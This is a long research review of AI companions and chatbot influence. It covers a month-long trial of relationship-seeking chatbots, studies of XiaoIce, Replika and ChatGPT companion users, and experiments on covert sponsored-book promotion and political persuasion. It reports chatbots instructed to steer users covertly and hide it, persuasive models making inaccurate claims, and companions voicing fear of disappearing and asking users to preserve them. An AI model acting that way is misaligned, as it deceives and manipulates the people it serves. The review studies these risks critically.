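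Companies may already be making their models more relationship-seeking. The team gave 100 prompts to each of 100 language models released from 2023 to 2025, including models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and had GPT-4.1 score the replies for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median model from 2025 behaved like the trial's chatbot at a dose of about +0.28. These scores come from single replies rated by one AI judge, and most people at the end of 2026 use newer models.

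Kirk and colleagues suggest that the usual training method helps explain the trend. Developers often train models on people's preferences in a single conversation, when the warm chatbots had their 11-point lead. If developers had collected ratings after a month, they would have seen a lead of only 4 points and had less reason to make the model so friendly.

Giving the AI a memory made surprisingly little difference. Participants rated how well it remembered them at 83.6 when it had a memory and 33.0 when it didn't. But memory did not make the AI more engaging, likeable or helpful, and it made it seem only slightly more like a friend (2.98 points). This counts against the idea in Kirk's earlier paper on socioaffective alignment that memory and personalisation strengthen the sense of a relationship. One possible reason is that people can mistake warmth for memory. Among participants whose chatbot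 had no memory, the warm versions scored 13.2 points higher for seeming to remember them. Remembering a few short chats may also matter less than remembering several years of conversation.

### One more case for every 11 people

Averages can hide people who respond unusually, so the team also estimated how each participant's liking and wanting changed over the month. Both rose in 45.2% of participants, and both fell in 18.1%. In 13.8%, liking rose while wanting fell. In 23.0%, wanting rose while liking fell, a pattern the team treats as a sign that dependency is forming.

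They expressed the effect of the chatbot on this last pattern as a number needed to harm, a figure from epidemiology. It gives the number of people who would have to be exposed to something for one more person to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk among the exposed − risk in the comparison group)

The number was 23 for warm chatbots compared with cold ones. It was 11 for people who discussed emotional topics with a warm chatbot compared with people who discussed politics with a cold one. The people who discussed emotional topics with a warm chatbot are the group in the trial closest to users of an AI companion.

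If 1,100 people spent a month discussing their personal lives with a warm chatbot and another 1,100 discussed policy with a cold one, a number needed to harm of 11 means that the first group would contain 1,100 / 11 = 100 more people with the dependency pattern. Combined with the reported odds ratio of 1.70, this implies roughly 300 cases in the first group and 200 in the second. About two-thirds of the cases in the first group would therefore have occurred even if those people had discussed policy with the cold chatbot.

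"Harm" is also a strong word for what the team counted. They sorted people by whether each trend went up or down, so in the main analysis a tiny fall in liking and a tiny rise in sadness were enough to count as harm. Because sadness rose in every group in the last week, people whose liking fell slightly could easily end up in the dependency category.

Some descriptions of the trial go further than its results. At AISI, Gausen (2025) presented it in a talk, *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, and the published summary refers to "addiction-like patterns". Kirk and colleagues themselves think displacement may be a better comparison, meaning that time with the AI replaces something healthier. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The review concluded that people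 can form meaningful bonds with them, but that the research does not yet demonstrate true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

The trial also gives only indirect support for the idea of a self-reinforcing cycle, in which using a companion makes people want more companionship from AI. Warm chatbots raised people's intention to seek it, but no one followed participants afterwards to see whether they downloaded a companion app. People with more separation distress also had stronger intentions, but this is a correlation, and someone who likes the idea of AI companionship may be sadder to lose it.

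### Mood and mental health

Some sadness at parting would be acceptable if warm chatbots made people happier or less lonely. Before and after the month, participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact. The team combined the answers into a score for emotional health and another for social health.

After a month, the estimated difference in emotional health between people with warm chatbots and people with cold ones was zero. The margin of error was 0.05 standard deviations either way, so the trial rules out all but a very small average effect over that period. Social health did not clearly differ either. Warm chatbots slightly improved people's mood just after a conversation, by 2.53 points, but this benefit faded over the four weeks.

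Talking about emotional matters left people with slightly worse emotional health than talking about politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The emotional conversations may not have hurt anyone, since people who had them for a month were no worse off than people who had only one conversation with the AI. Those who discussed politics for a month were a little better off. The team therefore suggests that emotional conversations may be a missed opportunity. But this relies on a comparison between the two studies, and people willing to discuss politics every weekday may have been doing better anyway.

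### Paid participants and a short acquaintance

Participants had twenty conversations of five to ten minutes each, or 100 to 200 minutes in total. XiaoIce's longest single conversation lasted almost nine times as long as the upper figure. The trial is long for a chatbot experiment, but its participants spent less time with the AI in a month than some users of companion apps spend in a day.

Participants were paid £12 an hour, with bonuses for completing each week. This kept dropout low, which makes the comparisons more reliable. It also means that the trial can't show whether people would have returned to a warm chatbot by choice, which is the most natural sign of wanting it. Outside the trial, people pick a companion, name it and stop using it if they don't like it. Those who stay are likely to become more attached than a random sample of adults would to a chatbot they didn't choose.

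The weekly questions may have affected the answers. Someone who is asked every Friday whether they feel sad that the conversations are over can guess what the researchers are interested in, especially if the chatbot keeps talking about its feelings.

Llama 3.1 70B was far smaller than the leading models even when the trial ran, between April and June 2025. Newer models are much better at conversation, which could make people more attached to them. Warmth could also matter less with newer models, if people value a capable assistant whatever its manner. We can't tell from the trial which is more likely.

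The study also used a general sample. Participants could press a button to report harm but used it only for technical problems, and 93.2% agreed that they had enjoyed the study. Kirk and colleagues mention lawsuits after the deaths of young chatbot users, and accept that the risk to vulnerable people may be more serious than anything they measured.

### Beliefs about AI

Participants rated whether they saw their AI as more like a tool or a friend, and those with warm chatbots answered 14.48 points closer to "friend" than those with cold ones. This was one of the largest effects in the trial, and it appeared within the first week and then stayed about the same. On average, participants still saw the AI as more of a tool.

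Much of this difference may be participants accurately noticing how the chatbots behaved, rather than being misled. The warm chatbots did behave more like friends, and in the preliminary study the team had used the same tool-to-friend scale to check that the steering vector worked.

The change in beliefs about consciousness is more striking because it concerns AI in general. Warm chatbots raised participants' ratings of how conscious AI assistants seem by 11.01 points, and their belief that AI really is conscious by 4.93 points. The belief score combined five questions, such as whether AI can feel emotions and whether it is upset when insulted. Most participants still thought that AI is not conscious.

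In the single-conversation study, the warm chatbots had no detectable effect on this belief (0.88 points). Kirk and colleagues conclude that people need repeated conversations before they generalise from one AI to all of them. But a single conversation may have had an effect that wore off before it was measured. Participants in that study answered the questions about a month after their conversation, whereas those in the month-long trial answered on the day of their last one.

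The researchers set how warm each chatbot would be and assigned participants to them at random, so the chatbots' behaviour must have caused the difference in beliefs about AI within the trial. Participants presumably did not know which setting they had, and they were supposed to be discussing their own lives or UK policy, not the nature of AI. Their beliefs shifted through a relationship, without anyone arguing for the change and probably without most people noticing why.

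However, this is a small shift in an unusual kind of belief. A chatbot's behaviour is evidence about what chatbots are like, even if it is poor evidence for consciousness, but its manner is no evidence about immigration or taxes. A warm chatbot also claims to have feelings, and some people may have believed it. Many people have also given little thought to whether AI is conscious, so their views on it are probably easier to change than their political views. If warm companions do lead millions of people to believe that AI has feelings, that could still matter politically, for instance in debates about whether AI systems should have rights.

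### The unreported political results

Kirk and colleagues collected data that could show whether a warm chatbot is better at changing political views, but they report no results on this. About 1,000 people in the trial discussed a policy with an AI that argued for one side, and rated their support for the policy before and after each conversation. If warmth makes an AI more persuasive, people with warm chatbots should have moved further towards the AI's position than other participants did. If a relationship has to develop first, that difference should have been larger in the fourth week than in the first.

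The trial also included three weekly tasks on influence. Participants discussed a moral dilemma with the AI in one, giving part of a £5 bonus to charity in another, and their willingness to continue with the study in the third. The paper leaves the results of these tasks for "a separate manuscript", which does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

AISI has since published a good deal on persuasion, but mostly as a subject separate from relationship-seeking. In her talk, Gausen treats relationship-seeking, persuasion and deception as three different ways AI can influence people. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reviews two years of research with more than 80,000 participants, and its opening example of AI outperforming human experts at persuasion comes from short text conversations.

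The charity results would be especially useful because participants who donate give up part of their bonus, while moving a slider is free.

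## Studies of people who already have AI companions

People who already have a companion chose it themselves, unlike participants in the month-long trial, and some have kept it for years, so they might be easier for an operator to influence. Researchers have surveyed and interviewed such people many times, but usually about loneliness, attachment or mental health. Participants who mention that a companion changed their beliefs or spending tend to do so only in passing.

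### XiaoIce's users

XiaoIce has had hundreds of millions of users, but researchers have published little about them. In *Social Chatbot*, Ali, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied whether people who feel anxious around others chat compulsively with XiaoIce. They collected data from young people, whom they expected to have symptoms of anxiety and to use XiaoIce often. That sample suits a study of compulsive use, but it can't show how common the problem is among users in general. We also learn little about influence from the study, since someone could chat with XiaoIce compulsively without changing their mind about anything.

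The Chinese study *Socialbots in the Context of Interaction* (Han, Zhang and Dou, 2025) used XiaoIce as its main example, but its 30 interviewees were specialists, including six from the XiaoIce company. The researchers concede that most of the interviewees make chatbots and that the harms may have been avoided or overlooked in the interviews.

These interviews are still useful because some of the developers explained how they handle a chatbot's opinions. The founder of one chatbot company said that a bot shouldn't start out taking sides, because users have different values, and that its values should change with the user's. But the company did make its bot speak well of almost every celebrity, because fans were bound to ask. XiaoIce's enthusiasm for Ashin would fit the same policy. A bot like this would mostly reinforce what its users already think, as Barnes expected of commercial chatbots.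 However, a technical lead at XiaoIce said the team wanted XiaoIce to make judgements and express its own views.

Journalists have interviewed a few users. Laurie Chen (2021), reporting for the news agency AFP, spoke to Laura, a 20-year-old student who had fallen in love with a male version of XiaoIce. He changed the subject whenever she brought up her feelings or meeting in person, and it took her months to realise that he was virtual. Melissa, a human resources manager in Beijing, told Euronews (2021) that she felt she was really in a relationship but could "still separate fact from fiction quite clearly". Sixth Tone, an English-language magazine in Shanghai, interviewed male users, one of whom had written to XiaoIce when he was suicidal. These users were clearly attached to XiaoIce, but reporters look for striking stories, and none of the three reports tested whether it had changed anyone's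 opinions.

Research on Chinese users of other companion apps has similar limits. Huang and Lan (2025), in *Personality Meets the Machine*, identified trust and addiction as key attributes of intimacy with an AI. This finding fits the second of the five steps, in which attachment raises trust. But people may also become intimate with a companion because they already trust it.

### A second chatbot for people who already had one

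In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when people who already have an AI companion start talking to a different chatbot. They first surveyed 303 American adults who used Replika or Character.AI. They then invited 139 of them, whose chat records covered several sessions, to talk once a week to Study Bot, a plain chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers instructed it to be an AI companion, to listen and respond, and to keep its replies short. It had no face, backstory or name of its own, but it could draw on earlier sessions. Of those invited, 110 took part in the first week and 84 remained by the fourth.

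Participants rated Study Bot on the same 22 measures they had used for their own companion. The table shows how far it fell short on five of them, in points on a seven-point scale:

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to think and act | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| User's engagement | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Depth of disclosure | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
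| Intensity of the bond | 0.92 | 1.17 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that from the third week, people's perceptions of Study Bot converged on those of their own companion. The gaps between the two did narrow from the second week, but most were about as large in the fourth week as in the first. People therefore seem to have got over an early disappointment more than they grew steadily closer to Study Bot. Depth of disclosure is an exception, as people said they confided more by the end.

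The team fitted a curve to four weeks of data and extended it to project that most ratings of Study Bot would match those of people's chosen companions between the fifth and eighth sessions. If the curve continued, people would soon prefer Study Bot, which seems unlikely.

People who engaged less with Study Bot were more likely to drop out, which would have raised the later averages. But dropout can't explain much of the recovery in the third week, because the number of participants fell only from 95 to 91.

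People who rated their own companion highly also tended to rate Study Bot highly, on every measure. They may have carried expectations over from one relationship to the next, or they may rate any chatbot highly. Asking them to rate something unrelated, such as a search engine, would have helped distinguish these explanations. *Digital Companionship* (2025), which compared users of ChatGPT and Replika, reports a surprising overlap in their personalities and mental health. This fits the idea that a relationship depends on the user as well as the product.

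Hwang and colleagues didn't measure trust, so we can only infer how quickly it would transfer from one companion to another. If it transfers as the ratings of Study Bot's abilities did, someone who already has a companion might trust a new one almost as much after a single conversation. A company that wanted to influence people could then recruit users of other apps instead of working for months to win their trust. The bond transferred less well. After four weeks, people still found Study Bot clearly less special than their own companion and still told it less.

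Fast transfer would also have an advantage for users, who could leave a company that treated them badly and soon feel at home elsewhere.

The study provides weaker evidence about what makes people attached. Hwang and colleagues propose a sequence in which people see a chatbot as able to think and act, feel a bond with it, engage with it more, and come to depend on it. They tested 840 versions of this sequence, using different measures for each stage, and all were statistically significant except those that involved how positive people's disclosures were. But participants gave all the ratings in one survey, so the data can't establish which stage came first. When the team put engagement before the bond, about half of the results still held.

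### Who influences an AI relationship

*Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 43 people about who influences their relationship with an AI. Respondents put themselves first, followed by the companion, the company that runs it, online communities, and finally friends and family. The difference between the respondents' own influence and the company's was statistically significant. The difference between the companion's and the company's was not, but with so few respondents, this doesn't mean that the two were equal.

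The question was about the relationship, such as how close it was or how the companion behaved, and not about the respondents' beliefs. It also separates the companion from the company, which is hard to do. Much of the companion's influence is also the company's, because the company trains the model, sets its limits and can replace it. Many participants, however, saw the two as separate. When an update changed their companion, they described the company as silencing or censoring him, as though he were still there underneath.

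Lee and colleagues also interviewed 13 people, whose relationships had lasted about ten months on average. None had set out to find a romantic partner, and some had first used the chatbot for job applications or creative writing. A few credited their companion with a significant change in their beliefs, and one had left a religion.

Leaving a religion is a much larger change than any experiment with a companion has produced. But the participant may have had doubts for years, and the companion may have argued against the religion or merely listened. We don't know what would have happened without the companion. The participant also noticed the influence and was willing to talk about it, so it wasn't covert in any simple sense.

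In the interviews, several participants said that being "called out" by their companion was a milestone in the relationship, and companions that disagreed seemed more authentic. An operator could therefore give a companion some opinions of its own without necessarily driving users away, and users might take its agreement more seriously if it sometimes disagreed.

### When the operator changes the companion

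In February 2023 the company behind Replika stopped its companions from engaging in erotic role-play, which many users had paid for. Users complained that their partners had turned cold, and some grieved as if they had lost someone. The next month the company restored the feature for people who had joined before the change. Lee and colleagues cite several studies in which updates to Replika caused users significant emotional harm. Researchers use the term "identity discontinuity" for cases where a companion no longer seems to be the same individual.

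Something similar happened to users of ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5 with little warning. People with companions had liked GPT-4o's humour and spontaneity. OpenAI had described the model as "overly flattering or agreeable", and Lee and colleagues suggest that this may have led to deeper attachments than its developers intended. After protests, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days, but only for paying subscribers, and withdrew it from ChatGPT altogether in February 2026. Lee and colleagues don't report how many people subscribed to keep their companion.

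To measure the reaction, the team collected 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with more than 75,000 members. A third of the discussion was about changes to models and ways of coping with them. Before GPT-5, the language on the forum had been growing slightly more positive. Afterwards it grew more negative, and the words people used suggested that they felt less in control. The decline was gradual, and new members may have joined to complain, so it doesn't show how any one person's feelings changed. One survey respondent, though, was glad that their companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic".

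Many people tried to get their companion back. They repeated phrases from earlier conversations to bring out the old personality, or used code words, such as "glow" for "love", to avoid the new restrictions. Others copied their records of the relationship to Claude, Grok or Gemini, or to a model on their own computer.

Many participants said that their companion had encouraged the move. Some companions had said they were afraid of disappearing or asked for documents that would preserve their memories, and Lee and colleagues think this probably motivated people to act. If so, OpenAI's model was persuading customers to take their companions to competitors. OpenAI presumably didn't intend this, which suggests that a companion can influence what people do without anybody steering it. But the users were already upset about the update and may have left anyway.

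These episodes show how much power an operator has over people who are attached to its companions, since it can take away something they love or charge them to keep it. The episodes are weaker evidence that an operator could change users' views without their noticing, because users noticed these changes at once and worked hard to undo them.

An update could also give researchers a way to measure influence. OpenAI changed many companions on a known date, for reasons unrelated to any particular user. If researchers had been asking ChatGPT users about their opinions every month, they could have checked whether those opinions changed more after the update among people with a companion than among people who used ChatGPT for spreadsheets.

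### Emotional use of ChatGPT

*ChatGPT使用频率越高,越容易陷入孤独?* ("Does Using ChatGPT More Make You Lonelier?"; Nolan, 2025) describes two studies of emotional use of ChatGPT by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. One was a four-week randomised trial with about 1,000 people, and the other was an automated analysis of nearly 40 million interactions. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. Those who trusted it more also tended to be more emotionally dependent on it.

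The trial assigned people to different ways of using ChatGPT, such as by text or by voice, but they chose how much to use it beyond a daily minimum. The results for heavy users are therefore correlations, and loneliness may have led people to use ChatGPT more. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, also at the MIT Media Lab, surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that use did not directly predict loneliness. Neuroticism, the size of people's social networks and problematic use were among the factors associated with loneliness.

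In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, OpenAI checked what people said against what they did, which outside researchers usually can't do. The team linked survey answers to users' accounts and ran software on their conversations to detect emotional content. To protect privacy, the software produced only categories, and nobody read or stored the conversations for the study. This method can show whether someone who calls ChatGPT a tool talks to it like a friend, but not whether ChatGPT recommended a product or a candidate, or whether the user followed the advice.

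Few studies follow people for longer. *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) describes one of severely lonely Chinese college students. After one, three and five months, those who used Replika were less lonely than at the start. Nobody seems to have tracked companion users' political views or purchases for that long.

### Benefits and a sense of control

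Many users say a companion has helped them, and the evidence for benefits is about as good as the evidence for harm. In their report on a workshop that Stanford ran with Anthropic, Linthicum and colleagues draw partly on a Stanford study of more than 1,000 Character.AI users. They list possible benefits such as less loneliness, a safe place to explore one's identity, and practice for talking to people. They think the features behind these benefits can also produce dependency, isolation and manipulation, and they leave open whether companions help or harm users overall.

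Lee and colleagues' interviewees mentioned similar benefits. Three had used their companion to work through trauma, and one called the relationship the most healing of their life. Some married interviewees said that talking to the AI first left them in a better state to talk to their spouse. A companion that helps someone become calmer or more sociable has influenced them, and they would probably be right to welcome that influence.

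Other reports of benefits are harder to assess. For *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners* (2026), Amelia Tait sent questions to two companions through their human partners. Teddy, a customised version of Claude, wrote that his partner Vera, a 44-year-old woman in Massachusetts, used to feel like a waste of space and had become kinder to herself. This may be true, but a model playing a devoted boyfriend is likely to write something like that even if it isn't.

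Users also have some control. Many of Lee and colleagues' participants wrote instructions for how their companion should behave and edited what it remembered. Rob, a software engineer in Tait's other couple, went further and wrote the platform that his girlfriend Lani runs on, so no companion company can change her instructions or sell her recommendations. But he still relies on language models, and unless he trained them himself, their developers shaped many of the opinions she expresses.

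Melissa is confident that she can separate fact from fiction, in the sense that she knows XiaoIce isn't human. But a person can know this about a companion without knowing why it recommended a particular song.

### Influence that users don't notice

People are often wrong about what has influenced them. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and tended to choose the pair furthest to the right. Nobody gave its position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

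A companion's influence could be hard to spot because it might consist of many small remarks over several months. Users might remember the reasons for a new opinion but forget where they first heard them, or they might have discussed the subject so often that they can't tell whose idea it was. People who tell a researcher that a companion hasn't changed their views may therefore be wrong. People who say it has may also be wrong, since they may credit a companion they love with a decision they would have made anyway.

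These studies also largely miss people who found a companion dull or left because it frightened them. Lee and colleagues recruited mostly from online communities for people with AI partners, and Hwang and colleagues needed people who were willing to share their chats. The participants are probably more attached than the average user, but they may also have had better experiences, so we can't assume that such studies exaggerate the harm.

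People who take up a companion also differ from people who don't. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) addresses this with quasi-experiments on social media data, which compare groups to imitate an experiment when researchers can't assign people at random. This is better than comparing users with everyone else, but if somebody downloads a companion the week after a divorce, it is still hard to tell whether the companion or the divorce changed what they post.

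Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University are studying court documents from cases of alleged harm, because chats are usually private and the researchers want to avoid relying on users' own accounts (Lindahl, 2026, *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*). They suspect that attachment makes people more open to harmful suggestions, but have not yet reported findings. Court documents can show in detail what a chatbot wrote and what the person did next, but they only cover cases where the alleged harm was serious enough for someone to sue.

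The Carnegie Mellon team is also simulating conversations between chatbots and AI models that play the users. This would let a developer test thousands of long relationships without putting anyone at risk. It should work well for finding out what a companion says to someone who has confided in it for months. It is less useful for finding out whether a person would believe the companion, because a model playing a lonely user may be much easier or much harder to persuade than a real one.

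## Experiments on hidden promotion and opinion change in short conversations

Several experiments since 2024 have tested whether a chatbot can steer people who use it only once. The researchers choose what the chatbot promotes, often without telling the participants, and compare their choices with those of a control group. These experiments cover the last two of the five steps, a change in beliefs or behaviour and the user's failure to notice the influence, but not the relationship between user and chatbot.

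### Sponsored e-books

Rinna's coupons were never tested in a controlled experiment, but *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports one on a similar kind of selling. The researchers asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495, and told them they would receive it afterwards. Software secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Because the books were marked at random, the sponsored ones were on average no better or worse than the rest, and someone who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

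Participants shopped in one of five ways:

- **Search:** a search page listed sponsored books first, without labels.
- **Chat with placement:** a chatbot showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally.
- **Chat with persuasion:** the chatbot had instructions to steer people towards sponsored books.
- **Persuasion with a label:** the chatbot did the same, but the team warned people about it and labelled the books "Sponsored".
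- **Hidden persuasion:** the instructions also told the chatbot to conceal what it was doing.

| | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat with placement | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with a label | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference unless the chatbot had instructions to persuade. An operator could add such instructions in a few minutes. The team tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found no significant differences between them.

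To measure detection accuracy, the researchers asked people after shopping whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each person's score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who had noticed no bias scored zero. In the ordinary persuasion group, only 22.3% noticed any bias, but about 80% of the books they named were sponsored, so the low scores come mainly from people who noticed nothing.

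The 35.1% in the labelled group is odd, since the labels were on the screen. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw them but didn't connect them with the chatbot's advice. Some may also have thought that a promotion they had been warned about didn't count as bias.

The label and warning reduced the choice of sponsored books by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. This is discouraging for rules that rely on disclosure, but the team chose the sample size to detect differences of about 10 points, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The team also tested the labelled and hidden versions about two weeks after the other three, with new participants, which makes comparisons between the two sets slightly less reliable.

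### Less than a dollar's worth of conviction

After choosing a book, people could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the five groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had genuinely convinced people, because those it had merely pushed into a choice would have been more likely to take the cash. When the team revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups and by 1.2 points in the search group.

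But books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, and about two-thirds of people preferred a dollar to a book. Most participants evidently didn't care much which book they got, or whether they got one at all, so their choice was easier to steer than a choice of car or pension would be. A real advertiser, though, would promote books that suited the reader instead of a random fifth of the catalogue, and might do better than 61.2%.

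### How the chatbots sold the books

Salvi and colleagues also compared how the chatbots described sponsored and unsponsored books. The chatbots used superlatives or emotional language for almost every sponsored book. They tailored descriptions to the reader more often for sponsored books, by 65 percentage points, and included caveats or warnings more often for unsponsored books, by 55 percentage points. They rarely told outright lies about the books.

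Playing down the alternatives seems to have worked better than praising the sponsored books. Readers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot was lukewarm about the others or described them flatly. This is a correlation, and the chatbots chose their own tactics, so they may have used different ones with readers who were easier to persuade. If playing down the alternatives did sway readers, the influence would be difficult to spot, since a reader is unlikely to wonder why a chatbot said little about a book they didn't buy.

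### What hiding the aim costs

Ordinary persuasion added about 41 points to the 20% expected by chance, and hidden persuasion added about 21, so concealment roughly halved the effect. It also reduced the share of people who noticed any bias from 22.3% to 14.6%. To hide its aim, the chatbot described the other books more fairly and tailored its praise less, which also made it less persuasive. Differences in tactics and wording account for over 90% of the gap between the two groups.

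Telling the chatbot to hide its aim probably didn't increase the number of people it influenced covertly. In the ordinary persuasion group, 61.2% chose a sponsored book and only 22.3% noticed any bias, so at least 39% must have chosen one without noticing. The same subtraction gives at least 26% for hidden persuasion. Both figures include people who would have chosen a sponsored book anyway. A shop that wanted to sell as many books as possible today would therefore have no reason to hide the chatbot's aim. The operator of a companion might still prefer to hide it, because a user who catches the companion selling things may leave, and the operator would lose years of subscription fees.

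### Chatbots that argued for a candidate

On the same day in December 2025, Nature and Science each published a study of political persuasion. In the Nature study, Lin and colleagues asked Americans before the 2024 presidential election to place themselves on a 100-point scale between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump. Participants then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one candidate. The study had 2,306 participants, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*

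The chatbot for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the one for Trump moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards him, according to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*, which includes an interview with one of the researchers. In the study, these effects were roughly four times as large as those of traditional advertising in the previous two elections. The points are on a scale where 100 is complete support for Harris, so they don't measure the percentage of voters who switched sides. Someone who moves from 10 to 14 will still vote for Trump.

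The effects were larger in other experiments. Smithsonian Magazine reports that among more than 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles, the chatbots shifted people who opposed a candidate by about ten points. The largest shift came in a test with 500 people on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. One likely reason is that few Americans were still making up their minds about Trump in late 2024, while many Massachusetts voters had probably given little thought to psychedelics.

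Participants in this study knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). The study therefore bears on the fourth step, whether beliefs change, but not on the fifth, whether people notice the influence.

### More claims, less accuracy

The Science study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), was much larger. In it, 19 models argued with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot for nine minutes on average, and rated the policy again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Talking to GPT-4o changed people's views 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written. Talking to GPT-4.5 changed them 52% more than reading its message.

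The team also compared eight ways of arguing, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values or presenting facts. Presenting facts worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Across the strategies, each additional claim that a fact-checker could test was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. In the Nature study, banning the chatbot from citing facts cut its effect by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland, according to Science in Poland.

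The models most likely to cite facts were also more likely to get them wrong. When one version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The team estimates that a system combining every persuasive feature it tested would shift people's opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they started out opposed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

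The false claims seem to be a by-product. When Hackenburg and colleagues instructed one model to make up information, it produced more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior researcher on both the Nature and Science studies, told Scientific American that a chatbot that runs out of accurate evidence "has to start grasping at straws".

People are bad at noticing these errors. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked participants whether the other side had lied or made things up. Their answers had almost no relation to how many of its claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). So even when a chatbot argues openly, people can fail to notice that some of its claims are false.

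### Training a model to change minds

In the Science study, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether they could train models to be more persuasive. They used 56,283 conversations to train GPT-4o to predict how far a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, a chatbot wrote at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, at least as large as the effect of one version of GPT-4o. For more advanced models, the average gain was under one point.

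XiaoIce chose its replies in a similar way, but its ranking model favoured replies likely to keep the conversation going. The system in the Science study shows that an operator can replace that goal with changing people's opinions. The system is also cheaper than Barnes expected, since she had budgeted for 30 million ten-minute chats. However, the opinions in its training data were measured just after each conversation, and she warned that such opinions poorly predict what people will think a month later.

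Personal information about the user made the models only slightly more persuasive. Giving a model the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it, and in some versions their age, party and other details, added less than half a point on average. This suggests that a detailed profile alone is not enough to make a chatbot much more persuasive, although a companion has far more information about someone who has confided in it for a year.

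Facts were important in producing these effects, which is a reason to doubt that a companion would match them in a single chat. In the later experiments against human experts, the AI wrote 294 words per reply and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted it to human speed and replies of about 50 words, it lost its advantage over champion debaters, although it still moved people's opinions by almost ten points. XiaoIce usually wrote a sentence or two, and a companion that answered casual remarks with long, factual replies would soon lose users.

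### Opinions and actions

A companion could affect an election by getting people to act on opinions they already have, without changing anyone's mind. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates. In the second of two experiments, a short conversation with an AI that argued for the petition raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic.

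The approaches that changed opinions most differed from those that got the most signatures. Giving information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. A mixture of techniques, such as helping people plan what to do or starting with a smaller commitment, increased signing the most, by 23.7 points. Because one experiment had only 15 combinations of model and approach and the other had only eight strategies, the team can't rule out a modest link between changing opinions and increasing signing.

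Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. So an operator who wanted to help one party might do better by having its companions remind sympathetic users to vote than by having them argue with unsympathetic ones. Users would also find a reminder harder to recognise as campaigning than an argument.

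### Models with a hidden political bias

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing covert political influence. The researchers had 299 Democrats and Republicans each talk to a version of GPT-3.5 with liberal, conservative or no added political instructions. They did not mention bias to the participants until the end.

In one task, people learned about obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. In the other, they played a mayor dividing a budget among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They proposed a split, discussed it with the chatbot and then revised it. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education by 5.7 points on average and gave veterans 5.5 points more. Republicans who talked to the liberal one cut public safety by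 6.6 points and gave education 5 points more.

The biased chatbots used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different things. The conservative one talked about safety and the sacrifices of veterans, while the liberal one talked about a fairer society. As in the e-book experiment, a chatbot could influence people through what it emphasised.

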